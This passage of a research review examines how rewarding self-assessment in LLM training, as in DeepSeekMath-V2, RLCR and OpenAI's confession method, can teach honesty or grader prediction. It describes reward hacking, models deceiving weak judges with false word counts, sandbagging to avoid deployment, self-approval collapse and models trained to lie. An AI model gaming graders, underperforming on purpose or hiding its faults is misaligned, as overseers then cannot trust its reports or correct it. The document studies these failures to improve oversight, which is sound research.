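The late version of o3 was much more sensitive than the early version to what it believed the grader would reward. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early version. One would expect similar honesty from DeepSeek's generator whenever the verifier is right. But o3 was not writing proofs, and Højmark and colleagues describe no reward for accurate self-assessment in its training. The result makes grader prediction a realistic possibility for DeepSeekMath-V2 but does not show that it happened there.

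Using the same model as verifier and meta-verifier further increases the reward for predicting the verifier. If the model wrongly sees a gap in a terse step when checking the proof, it will probably also accept that gap as real when checking the generator's self-analysis. The chance that an invented fault gets past the meta-verifier may then be well above 50%, the point at which inventing it starts to raise the generator's expected reward. A separately trained meta-verifier would be more likely to reject it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) addresses the general problem by identifying which flaws of a given model judge a second model will exploit when trained against it, so that developers can screen judges in advance.

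The value of c is also likely to fall as the generator improves, because the remaining flaws in its proofs are harder to see. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking advanced proofs, describes errors in difficult proofs as "often plausible and intricate" and says that only some independent verification attempts may find the critical one. Its system therefore checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check.

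The same method could restore the incentive to admit flaws. If each reading has a 30% chance of catching the flaw and the readings are independent, eight readings catch it about 94% of the time. Admitting the flaw would then earn far more than a false claim. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, eight readings reject about a third of sound proofs, which creates a new incentive for the generator to invent faults. DeepSeek's automated labelling limits false rejections by using meta-verification to confirm each fault. Shao and colleagues don't say whether the verifier's score in the generator's reward came from one reading or several.

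The reward probably teaches the model to find the errors that a verifier usually catches, since assessing the proof honestly and predicting the verifier's verdict both require finding them. The incentive to overclaim is strongest for gaps that only the model knows about, which are also the gaps readers most need to be told about.

### Why the training record can't settle it

DeepSeek probably can't tell from its training logs whether the reward teaches honesty or prediction of the verifier. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that such logs aren't enough to settle even a simpler question, whether the accepted responses are correct. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides the reward.) They assume a fixed verifier that either accepts or rejects each response. It never rejects a correct response but may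 accept wrong ones.

The proof compares two possible worlds in which the verifier accepts exactly the same responses. Every accepted response is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. If the same model starts training in both worlds with the same random choices, it receives the same first problem, writes the same response and gets the same reward, so it makes the same update. Every later step is identical for the same reason, so both training records contain the same responses, rewards and parameter updates. A monitor that uses only this record must either raise a false alarm in the first world or miss the errors in the second.

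It follows that no monitor is guaranteed to identify the wrong accepted responses from the record alone, even if developers know that some exist. It also follows that no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer, because a change that helps in one possible world can do harm in another.

Correctness can fall as the reward rises. Moya and colleagues give an example with one problem and three possible responses: a correct one, a wrong one that the verifier accepts, and one that it rejects. If the accepted wrong response is already more common than the correct one, training increases its share of the accepted responses. This could easily happen on a hard olympiad problem if the generator often writes plausible but broken proofs and rarely writes sound ones. DeepSeek's reward would give a broken proof 1.00 if the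 verifier accepted it and the generator declared it correct.

They also showed the effect in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues then added audits, which check whether an accepted answer is correct, and used the results to steer training away from the errors. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

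The experiment made cheating unusually easy, and the theorems don't fit DeepSeek's system exactly, because its verifier has three grades, sometimes rejects sound proofs, and changes between rounds. Moya and colleagues note that allowing for rejected sound proofs doesn't make the record more useful to a monitor, because it only adds to the possibilities the monitor would have to tell apart. Retraining the verifier doesn't obviously help either if models alone produce the new labels, since nothing in the loop then depends on whether a proof is really sound. Experts' scores supplied outside information in DeepSeek's early rounds, but in the last two rounds experts' judgments served only as a quality check.

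The theorems also don't rule out finding the errors by reading the logged proofs. A mathematician who does this is performing an audit, because they use knowledge that isn't in the record.

An audit can show that a generator gave full marks to a flawed proof, but not whether the generator failed to detect the flaw or predicted that the verifier would miss it. Agreement between self-scores and verifier scores could rise in either case. To distinguish the two, researchers need cases where the generator's information about a proof conflicts with the verifier's likely verdict. Experiments with independent judges are intended to provide such cases.

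## What happens when self-assessment is rewarded against known answers?

When a question has a known answer, a program can check both the model's answer and the model's verdict on that answer. The program makes almost no mistakes, so a model that learns to predict its results has learned to recognize right answers. Experiments on such tasks therefore show how well a model can learn to assess itself when there are almost no verifier errors to copy, and which failures still occur.

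### Measuring calibration

Researchers often measure the accuracy of stated confidence with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, for example ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|

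Here n<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

A model can have a low ECE even if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0. Damani and colleagues saw something similar on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset. A model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer, and it looked well calibrated because it happened to get about 90% right.

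Another metric, the AUROC, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward, on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and gave a confidence between 0 and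 1.

The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. "Other tasks" are averages over benchmarks from outside the training domain.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
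| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, RLCR after a supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

On the tasks it was trained for, the model became much better calibrated and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The AUROC also rose from about chance to almost 0.7, so the model's confidence had become modestly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, not just lower across the board. The same training on HotpotQA worked about as well for another model, OLMo-2-7B, cutting its ECE from 0.38 to 0.09, but it did less for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

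Calibration carried over only partly to other tasks. On those tasks, RLCR roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) compared with ordinary training, but an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. When the model gave several contradictory answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

The warm-up in the last row was meant to improve the written analyses, which had been generic in mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore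 came from a formatting habit picked up in mathematics, not from lost knowledge.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. The model with ordinary training may have been at a disadvantage because it had never practised stating its confidence, but when Damani and colleagues prompted the HotpotQA version of it to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE only fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

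They also trained a separate classifier of the same size to read the ordinary model's solutions and estimate the chance that each was right. If a model knows about weak points in its solutions that a reader can't see, its own confidence should be more informative than the classifier's. On HotpotQA, RLCR was only slightly ahead, with an AUROC of 0.69 to the classifier's 0.66. In mathematics the classifier was ahead, 0.78 to 0.67, and RLCR matched it only after the warm-up. The two methods judged solutions by different models, so the comparison is imperfect, and RLCR did better on unfamiliar tasks. Still, the mathematics results give no sign that the model was reporting private knowledge about its solutions.

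### What the reward for confidence can cost

If self-assessment has a large enough weight in the reward, a model can score higher by failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues observed this in the extreme case, when they rewarded only calibration in a model that could already answer HotpotQA questions. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy 0%.

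They prevented this by applying the calibration reward only to the tokens of the analysis and the confidence statement. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08. This supports crediting the answer and the assessment separately, although RLCR, which uses one combined reward, was still better calibrated.

A milder loss of accuracy can occur even when the reward includes correctness. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) reran RLCR on mathematics with a broader test that included hard contest problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% after RLCR, compared with 56.9% after ordinary training, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.1%, compared with 59.5%. The proof that RLCR favors the most accurate answers applies to a model that maximizes the reward, but a real training run can end well short of that maximum.

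Lee and Lee recovered much of the loss by asking the model for a second confidence score, for whether its reasoning is correct. Their reward penalizes any gap between the two scores when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Accuracy rose to 56.5% for Qwen and 56.7% for Llama, and calibration error fell by 0.04 for both.

This reward does not check the reasoning, though a stated confidence in the reasoning seems like what a reader of proofs would want. When bad reasoning reaches the right answer, the model gets the highest reward by stating full confidence in both the reasoning and the answer. Lee and Lee report that the model's confidence in its reasoning became more accurate, but they used a language model to judge the reasoning and acknowledge that it can make errors.

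### Verdicts without probabilities

Some methods train the model to give a verdict instead of a probability. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When they later asked the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, hardly better than after ordinary training. They explain that with such a reward, the model learns only whether its confidence is above a threshold. DeepSeek's self-scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 have the same limitation.

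Pan and colleagues developed FABSVer, a training method in which the model gives a solution and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" in the same response. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way gave the right verdict 73.7% of the time on average across five benchmarks, compared with 46.6% after ordinary training. It also solved slightly more problems, 44.1% compared with 41.7%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, right verdicts rose from 26.8% to 79.8%.

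This measure can overstate how well a weak model assesses its own work. The smaller model scored higher, but it solved only 26.6% of the problems, so it could have got 73.4% of its verdicts right by rejecting everything. The table shows the same calculation for the larger model, based on the published results.

| Benchmark | Problems solved | Right verdicts | Right verdicts if the model always gave the better single verdict |
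|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.4% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% | 70.1% | 59.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 53.1% | 76.9% | 53.1% |
| Minerva | 35.4% | 47.5% | 64.6% |

On three of the benchmarks, the model clearly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. On AIME, its verdicts were no more accurate than rejecting every answer would have been, and on Minerva they were much less accurate than that. Training with an answer key therefore taught the model to assess its own answers, but not on every kind of problem.

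Pan and colleagues also report that, early in training, the models declared almost all of their answers correct. As the answers improved, more of these verdicts were right, so the reward for verification rose without the models learning to detect errors. The models started to identify their mistakes only when their answers stopped improving so quickly. Pan and colleagues call the early phase free-riding and the later one forced learning.

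A generator can also earn DeepSeek's self-assessment reward without checking its proofs. If it always gives itself a score of 1, its agreement with the verifier rises as its proofs get better. A rising self-assessment reward during training would therefore not show that the generator had become better at finding faults.

### When one model writes and judges

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs and to judge them. For each problem, the model writes several programs and compares them two at a time, scoring each from 1 to 10. Test cases determine which programs are correct. Let y be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and let v be the model's score rescaled to between 0 and 1. The reward for judging is based on 1 − |v − y|, the same measure of agreement that DeepSeek uses.

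Singh and colleagues guard against two failures. In the first, which they call "Safe Bet Collapse", the model gives every program a score near 0.5. Such scores are never very wrong, but they don't separate good programs from bad ones. To prevent this, they give no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the truth, so the model must give a correct program at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2 to be rewarded.

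Their explanation doesn't quite fit the formula. As with DeepSeek's agreement term, a judge with any skill would get a higher average reward by giving full marks or none than by giving 0.5.

The evidence for this failure is also thin. Singh and colleagues report that, in a version of the method that scores one program at a time, solution writing collapsed without the 0.2 limit. They give no figures, and a collapse in solution writing does not show that the judge gave 0.5 to everything. The limit may still be necessary for stable training.

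In the other failure, the "Empty Solution Loop", the model learns to write empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to judge. The remedy is to train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. Singh and colleagues say the generator "may" collapse this way, but they don't report measuring it. In their design, each program's own reward depends only on whether it passes the tests, so any pressure toward bad programs would have to come indirectly, through the parameters that writing and judging share.

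The pressure is more direct in DeepSeek's design, where a single reward covers both the proof and the assessment, although the larger weight on the proof counters it. V1's remedy excludes problems on which every attempt fails. This would work against DeepSeek's purpose, because those are the problems on which a generator most needs training to report that its proof has failed.

Unlike DeepSeek's paper, V1 also compares a model rewarded for both writing and judging with the same model rewarded for writing alone, using the same number of samples for each. The version that used half its samples for judging solved 2.7 to 2.9 percentage points more problems in a single attempt on two editions of LiveCodeBench, and 8.7 points more on CodeContests. Learning to judge can therefore make a model better at writing, at least when exact tests supply the labels.

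Comparing solutions also helps a model choose among them. In one example, an untrained model scored 16 programs separately and gave 12 of them 10 out of 10, although only four were correct. It chose a wrong program this way, but a correct one when it compared the programs in pairs. However, a comparison only shows which candidate looks better, so it produces a winner even when every candidate is wrong. A proof-writing model needs to judge whether a proof is correct so that it can report when it has failed.

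### When a model's own verdict is its reward

V1's model judges its own programs, but its reward for those judgments depends on test cases. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without such outside labels. The task was following instructions, such as keeping to a length limit or avoiding a certain word. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote a response, checked it against a list of requirements, and received a reward for those it judged it had met.

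Dash and colleagues measured real performance with IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether responses follow the instructions. The model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. They attribute the drop to "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly everything it writes.

The model can raise such a reward by writing better responses or by approving more of them. Both changes happen in the same parameters, and nothing in the training algorithm favors writing better responses. Approving more is usually easier, and once the model approves everything, the reward no longer provides a signal for improving its responses.

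An external verifier with fixed parameters prevents this, because training can't make it more lenient. The model can increase its reward only by writing responses that the verifier scores highly. The IFEval score rose to 84.2% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier and to 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. These verifiers were far from perfect. In a test on responses from the untrained model, the smaller one marked about 28% of the unmet requirements as met.

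The verifier still needs some skill of its own. When Dash and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model as the verifier, the score neither collapsed nor improved, and was 73.8% after 200 steps. They kept self-verification stable by training the model on requirements with known labels, taking several votes on each requirement, and penalizing approvals of responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

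DeepSeek's generator can't raise its reward just by approving its own proofs, because its self-score has to match a separate verifier's score. Within a round of training, this keeps the generator from learning to approve every proof. The protection is weaker between rounds, because models alone supplied the verifier's labels in the last two rounds and leniency could build up slowly.

A model can still exploit the errors that a fixed verifier already makes, but it can't create new ones.

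### A right verdict with no diagnosis

DeepSeek added its meta-verifier because a verifier can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) argue in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that a verifier can learn from final answers whether a solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong.

Researchers tested this by having Qwen3-8B solve hard mathematics problems over up to 20 rounds of revision. In each round, a verifier accepted the solution or rejected it with feedback. Rewarding the verifier for accurate verdicts helped only marginally. The researchers then showed the verifier a reference solution, which makes errors easier to locate, and trained it to give the same feedback without the reference. On problems the original model had solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts, final accuracy was 27.4% with this verifier and 20.6%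 with an untrained one.

To measure how much the feedback helped apart from the verdict, Wu and Raghunathan ran the loop with verdicts that were always right. As a baseline, they told the model only that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Feedback from an untrained verifier about where the error lay improved on this by 5.2 percentage points, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

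Wu and Raghunathan also tried a reward modeled on DeepSeek's meta-verifier, with GPT-5.2 rating the feedback, but it had little effect. This is weak evidence against DeepSeek's method, because DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on experts' ratings and GPT-5.2 was only a stand-in for it. But the result shows that adding a model to rate the feedback doesn't guarantee better feedback.

Their results also suggest that DeepSeek's practice of revising a proof until the self-score is 1 risks producing proofs that pass the check without being correct. With an untrained verifier, the scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. With the trained verifier, a solution accepted after more rounds was more likely to be right.

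Self-criticism can help even if it isn't rewarded directly. Wu and Raghunathan started with a model that had stopped improving under ordinary training. They trained it further, letting it criticize and revise its solutions but rewarding only the correctness of the final answer. Its accuracy on first attempts, before any criticism, rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. Because no one grades the self-assessment, the model has no incentive to predict a grader's opinion of it. The model also has no direct incentive to tell the reader about remaining errors.

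### From known answers to proofs

Some of these results should apply to proofs because they depend on how the reward works, not on where the labels come from. If only calibration is rewarded, a model can get reward by failing and predicting that it failed, whether a program or a verifier judges the answer. A model that sets its own reward can become lenient in grading itself on any task. For proofs, judging whether the work is correct is an even poorer substitute for identifying its errors, because the reasoning is what the model is asked to produce.

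RLCR's success is harder to transfer to proof writing. Its labels were almost always true, so a model that learned to match them better also assessed itself better. A proof-writing model would have to use a verifier's verdict as the label, and a proper scoring rule would then reward it for stating the probability that the verifier accepts the proof, rather than the probability that the proof is correct.

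Suppose a verifier accepts every sound proof and 30% of flawed ones. If a generator estimates a 60% chance that its proof is sound, it should estimate the chance of acceptance at 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. A Brier score based on the verifier's verdicts would therefore reward it most for stating 72%. Its calibration error against those verdicts could be 0 even though it would overstate the chance that the proof is sound by 12 percentage points every time.

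Developers could instead teach calibration on problems with known answers and hope that it extends to proofs. RLCR's partial transfer gives some reason to try this, but none of its tests involved proofs. Calibration about answers may also be the wrong skill to teach, because models such as o3 often reach a right answer without a valid proof. A model could be well calibrated about its answers and still badly overconfident about the arguments for them.

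Many contest problems have published proofs, which could also be a source of labels. But a correct proof can use a different approach from the published one, and a verifier trained by comparing the two might treat the difference as an error.

True labels for proofs are expensive, but experts could grade a sample of 400 proofs in which the generator had stated about 72% confidence. If only 60% of such proofs were sound, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect the 12-point gap that the verifier's own labels would not show.

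## Does it help to reward honesty separately from the task?

DeepSeek adds the reward for self-assessment to the reward for the proof. In December 2025, OpenAI published a method that keeps the two separate. OpenAI trained a model to follow each answer with a second output, called a confession, and rewarded the confession only for honesty. The early results are good, but researchers disagree about whether the training made the model more honest or only more thorough. It is also unclear how well the method would work for proofs, because confessions work best when a model knows what it did wrong.

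### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, then tells it to write a report on that answer. The report has three parts:

- a list of every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met, whether the user stated it or only implied it
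- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgment calls

A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. Training applies this score only to the confession, so an admission doesn't change the reward for the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an "anonymous tip line". A model that cheated can be rewarded for admitting it and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

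The judge has no answer key showing whether the model complied, so it relies on the evidence in the confession and its own reading of the answer. Developers can therefore add confessions to any reinforcement learning task, not only to tests where they planted the misbehavior.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it cheat, break instructions or make up facts. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, apparently counted over all responses, since OpenAI sorts every response into one of four outcomes. If the model misbehaved in half of its responses, it would have hidden or missed 8.8% of its misbehavior. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

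### Why telling the truth might be the easiest path

The judge of a confession can make mistakes, just like the judge of an answer. Barak and colleagues hypothesize that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, even when the model could fool the judge.

In one example, a model attempting a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a hack, so hacking has the higher expected reward. In its confession, the model could deny the hack and might again fool the judge half the time. It could instead show exactly how it hacked the test. If the judge confirms a true admission more than half the time, admitting the hack earns more reward than denying it.

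Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that true admissions will usually convince the judge. A model that cheated on purpose already has the evidence, and the judge only has to check one named fault instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

The threshold of one half is specific to the example. Let d be the chance that the judge notices a fault without help, and v the chance that it accepts a true admission of that fault. If the judge gives either full reward or none, hiding the fault earns the reward with probability 1 − d and admitting it with probability v. Honesty has the higher expected reward when v is greater than 1 − d. For example, a judge that misses 90% of such faults would have to accept more than 90% of true admissions to favor honesty.

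A critic of the method described a case where it fails. If the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an explanation of it, hiding the tampering succeeds 99.9% of the time and admitting it only 95% of the time. OpenAI's researchers replied that they were exploring judges with more computing time than the model, and a heavy penalty for leaving tampering out of a confession. In this example, the penalty would have to be about 49 times the normal reward to cancel the advantage of hiding, assuming that a misunderstood admission earns nothing. Giving the judge more computing time seems better, because it could make the judge more likely both to notice tampering and to understand an admission.

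Bottman and Oblomkov studied a similar comparison, between a verified admission and an unchecked claim, and found that the order of training matters. They first rewarded a small model on logic puzzles only for verdicts with valid evidence. Then they switched to a reward under which the original model would have earned more by bluffing. At the end of each of three runs, the model still gave the honest verdict 78% to 82% of the time. Models trained under the second reward from the start gave it only 20% to 47% of the time. Developers might get a similar benefit by starting confession training on faults that are easy to demonstrate, though nobody has shown this for confessions.

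### An answer that fools the judge and a confession that doesn't

OpenAI tested the hypothesis by deliberately having a weak judge grade both the answer and the confession. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef about trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words.

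According to Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, the judge caught about half of the rule-breaking answers at the start of training and a smaller share later. The confessions improved over the same period, until the model admitted almost every failure. For the chef's letter, for example, it reported that it had labelled the sentences with the required counts but had not met them.

This is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade an answer can still reward an honest report on it. The judge could also have accepted false confessions, but the model didn't learn to write them. The task favors the argument, though, because its faults are easy to check. If a report says the first sentence has the wrong number of words, anyone can count them. Few faults in a long proof are so easy to confirm.

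The experiment also lacks a comparison run in which the model learned to fool the judge without training on confessions. Such a run would show how much of the improvement came from the confession reward.

A later replication by an independent researcher only partly supports the result. It used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, and a similar word-count task. Over 100 training steps the confessions became more honest, even though the model still labelled sentences with false counts in 81% of its final answers. But the model never discovered this trick on its own, so the researcher had to tell it to print a count after each sentence. The confession reward also came from a program that counted the words, so the replication couldn't test whether a weak judge is enough.

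The researcher also used the system prompt to pressure the trained model. Telling it that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against it, didn't make its confessions less honest. But when directly ordered to claim full compliance, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

### Where confessions fail

OpenAI found that when GPT-5 Thinking failed to confess, it was usually confused. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Barak and colleagues also say models confess less reliably after a misunderstanding than after intentional misbehavior. This fits their argument, because a model that hasn't detected a fault has no evidence of it to present.

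The follow-up compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. A separate judge sorted each confession by how clearly it admitted the misbehavior. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name a specific objective it had failed because of the misbehavior, and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training changed little, because the model seldom accused itself falsely even before training.

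One test showed the opposite trend, with full confessions seeming to become less common after training. It measured sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer incorrectly. Barak and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline. In these cases, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

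OpenAI's researchers later agreed that confessions are better at revealing what a model did than why it did it. This limitation matters less for proofs than for sandbagging, because a reader who learns that step 4 fails can act on that without knowing whether the model was careless or bluffing. But the sandbagging result also shows that a true confession can omit the most incriminating part. A proof-writing model could likewise report a small slip without mentioning that a lemma is missing.

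### More honest or more thorough?

Sam Marks, who works on honesty at Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI's training had improved honesty at all. He first suggested that the model might have learned to match the confession grader's criteria for a correct confession in ambiguous cases. The same worry applies to DeepSeek's generator and its verifier.

Wu and Boaz Barak replied that the test results came from a different grader than the one used in training. The training judge had a general prompt and scored how accurate the report was, while the test judge had a different prompt and checked whether the report revealed one particular misbehavior, such as answering questions wrongly on purpose. The test tasks were also unlike the training tasks. A model that had only learned what the training judge scored highly would have had no obvious advantage with the test judge.

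Marks accepted this and withdrew the suggestion. He then proposed that the trained model was more thorough, or simply better at the job of writing confessions, and that this was a useful gain but not a gain in honesty. Three facts support him:

- GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without training, as Barak acknowledged.
- Barak also acknowledged that the team had chosen the tests to provoke bad behavior in the answer, not dishonesty in the confession.
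- Wu's team looked through the failed confessions of the untrained model and found none in which it had left something out on purpose. They had found none in the trained model either.

If the untrained model wasn't hiding anything, training had no deliberate concealment to remove. Wu agreed that Marks might be right but wouldn't rule out some improvement in honesty. He also pointed out a possible flaw in his own results. The training judge tended to score longer confessions higher, and a longer confession contains more sentences that the test judge might mistake for an admission. False confessions did rise slightly on some tests.

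Wu's best counterexample was the word-count experiment, because the model there had learned to deceive its judge without being told to. He expected confessions would have been much less accurate without the confession reward. Marks expected no decline. In unpublished coding experiments, he had seen no sign that models became more likely to conceal hacks in follow-up questions as they learned to hack, and he thought their confessions might even improve. The missing comparison run would settle this.

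Wu also argued that, for most practical purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. That seems right if the goal is only accurate reports, but it isn't enough to find out whether a model would report a fault it had noticed and could gain by hiding.

The replication supports Marks's explanation. Its author asked several models with no confession training to number every word in their private reasoning before writing the report, and most of the false confessions disappeared. Larger models were also more likely to count without being told. At this scale, most of the false confessions evidently came from models that hadn't checked. The models might also have inferred from the instruction that their reader could count, but the author thought this unlikely in such small models.

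### Training models that really do lie

Marks argued that honesty training generalizes to new situations only if it includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied. A model learns nothing about honesty from practising true answers it would have given anyway.

His main positive evidence comes from *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), work he did with others at Anthropic. The paper studied Claude models in five settings where they often made false statements. In one, Claude chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions if the user seemed to have harmful plans. In another, the researchers had trained it to follow a coded instruction and deny that the instruction existed.

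The researchers then trained the models on unrelated examples of honesty under pressure. In one example, a car adviser is instructed to play down serious faults but admits to this instruction when the user asks about deceptive goals. The average rate of honest responses across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when the researchers also used a prompt that encouraged honesty. Training on ordinary code or web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement wasn't only a result of further training making the models forget how to lie.

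The evidence for "only" in Marks's claim is thinner. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to report their own falsehoods and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The reports identified the hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. Without the training, the models lied and the score was 0. The main experiment also taught the model to lie in half of its first answers. Marks learned from a co-author that without this part the training had almost no effect, because the model already answered every follow-up question honestly.

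DeepSeek's training meets part of this condition. Its generator overclaimed before the researchers added the self-assessment reward, so there was something to correct. But Shao and colleagues don't know how many of those overclaims concerned flaws the generator had noticed. If nearly all were oversights, the reward mainly taught the generator to check better.

Wang and colleagues also tried something close to a confession. They trained their models to be completely honest in a specially marked mode, hoping this mode would keep the models' knowledge without their tendency to lie. This worked no better than general honesty training. The models still sometimes lied in the honest mode, and training in that mode made their ordinary answers more honest too. Barak thinks OpenAI's results give some reason for optimism about a separate honest channel, and Marks also expects someone will get one to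 work.

Results from models that were taught to lie, whether good or bad, are also hard to interpret, because researchers often can't confirm that these models believe the opposite of what they say (Cooney, Africa and Irving, *Did you lie?*). Wang and colleagues checked for this in their own experiments, for example by asking the same questions without the pressure to lie. They were least sure about the setting most like proof writing, in which a model was trained to solve mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contained a password. When that model continued the conversation in the user's voice, it called its wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also called its right solutions wrong 40% of the time. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) avoid artificial lies by studying Chinese open-weight models that developers trained to censor political topics. Those models often make false statements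 about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly.

### One reward or two

DeepSeek combines the rewards for the proof and the self-analysis into a single total, which can make the model less likely to honestly admit that its proof failed. OpenAI's method avoids this by rewarding the self-analysis separately.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out, however, that confessions train the same parameters that the model uses for its normal work, so they could in theory make that work worse. The paper instead trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers switch off while the model writes its answer. This would protect a generator's proofs from side effects. But learning to judge its proofs could then no longer help the generator write better ones, as Singh and colleagues found it did for programs.

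Neither design removes the reward for a broken proof that the verifier accepts, and lowering that reward when the model admits a flaw would discourage it from admitting flaws. Developers could instead train the next verifier on the admitted flaws, so that later proofs with the same flaws receive less reward.

### What the judge gets to read

The judge reads the confession together with the answer, so an admission can point the judge to a fault it would have missed. DeepSeek's design, by contrast, rewards a generator for reporting a fatal flaw only if the verifier also finds the flaw on its own.

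The table compares the two arrangements when the generator knows about a fatal flaw in its proof. The values are calculated as fractions of the largest possible reward for the assessment, assuming that a judge who reads a true admission confirms it 90% of the time, whether or not the verifier found the flaw.

| Chance that the judge finds the flaw unaided | Claiming the proof is correct, either design | Admitting the flaw, DeepSeek's design | Admitting the flaw, confession design |
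|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

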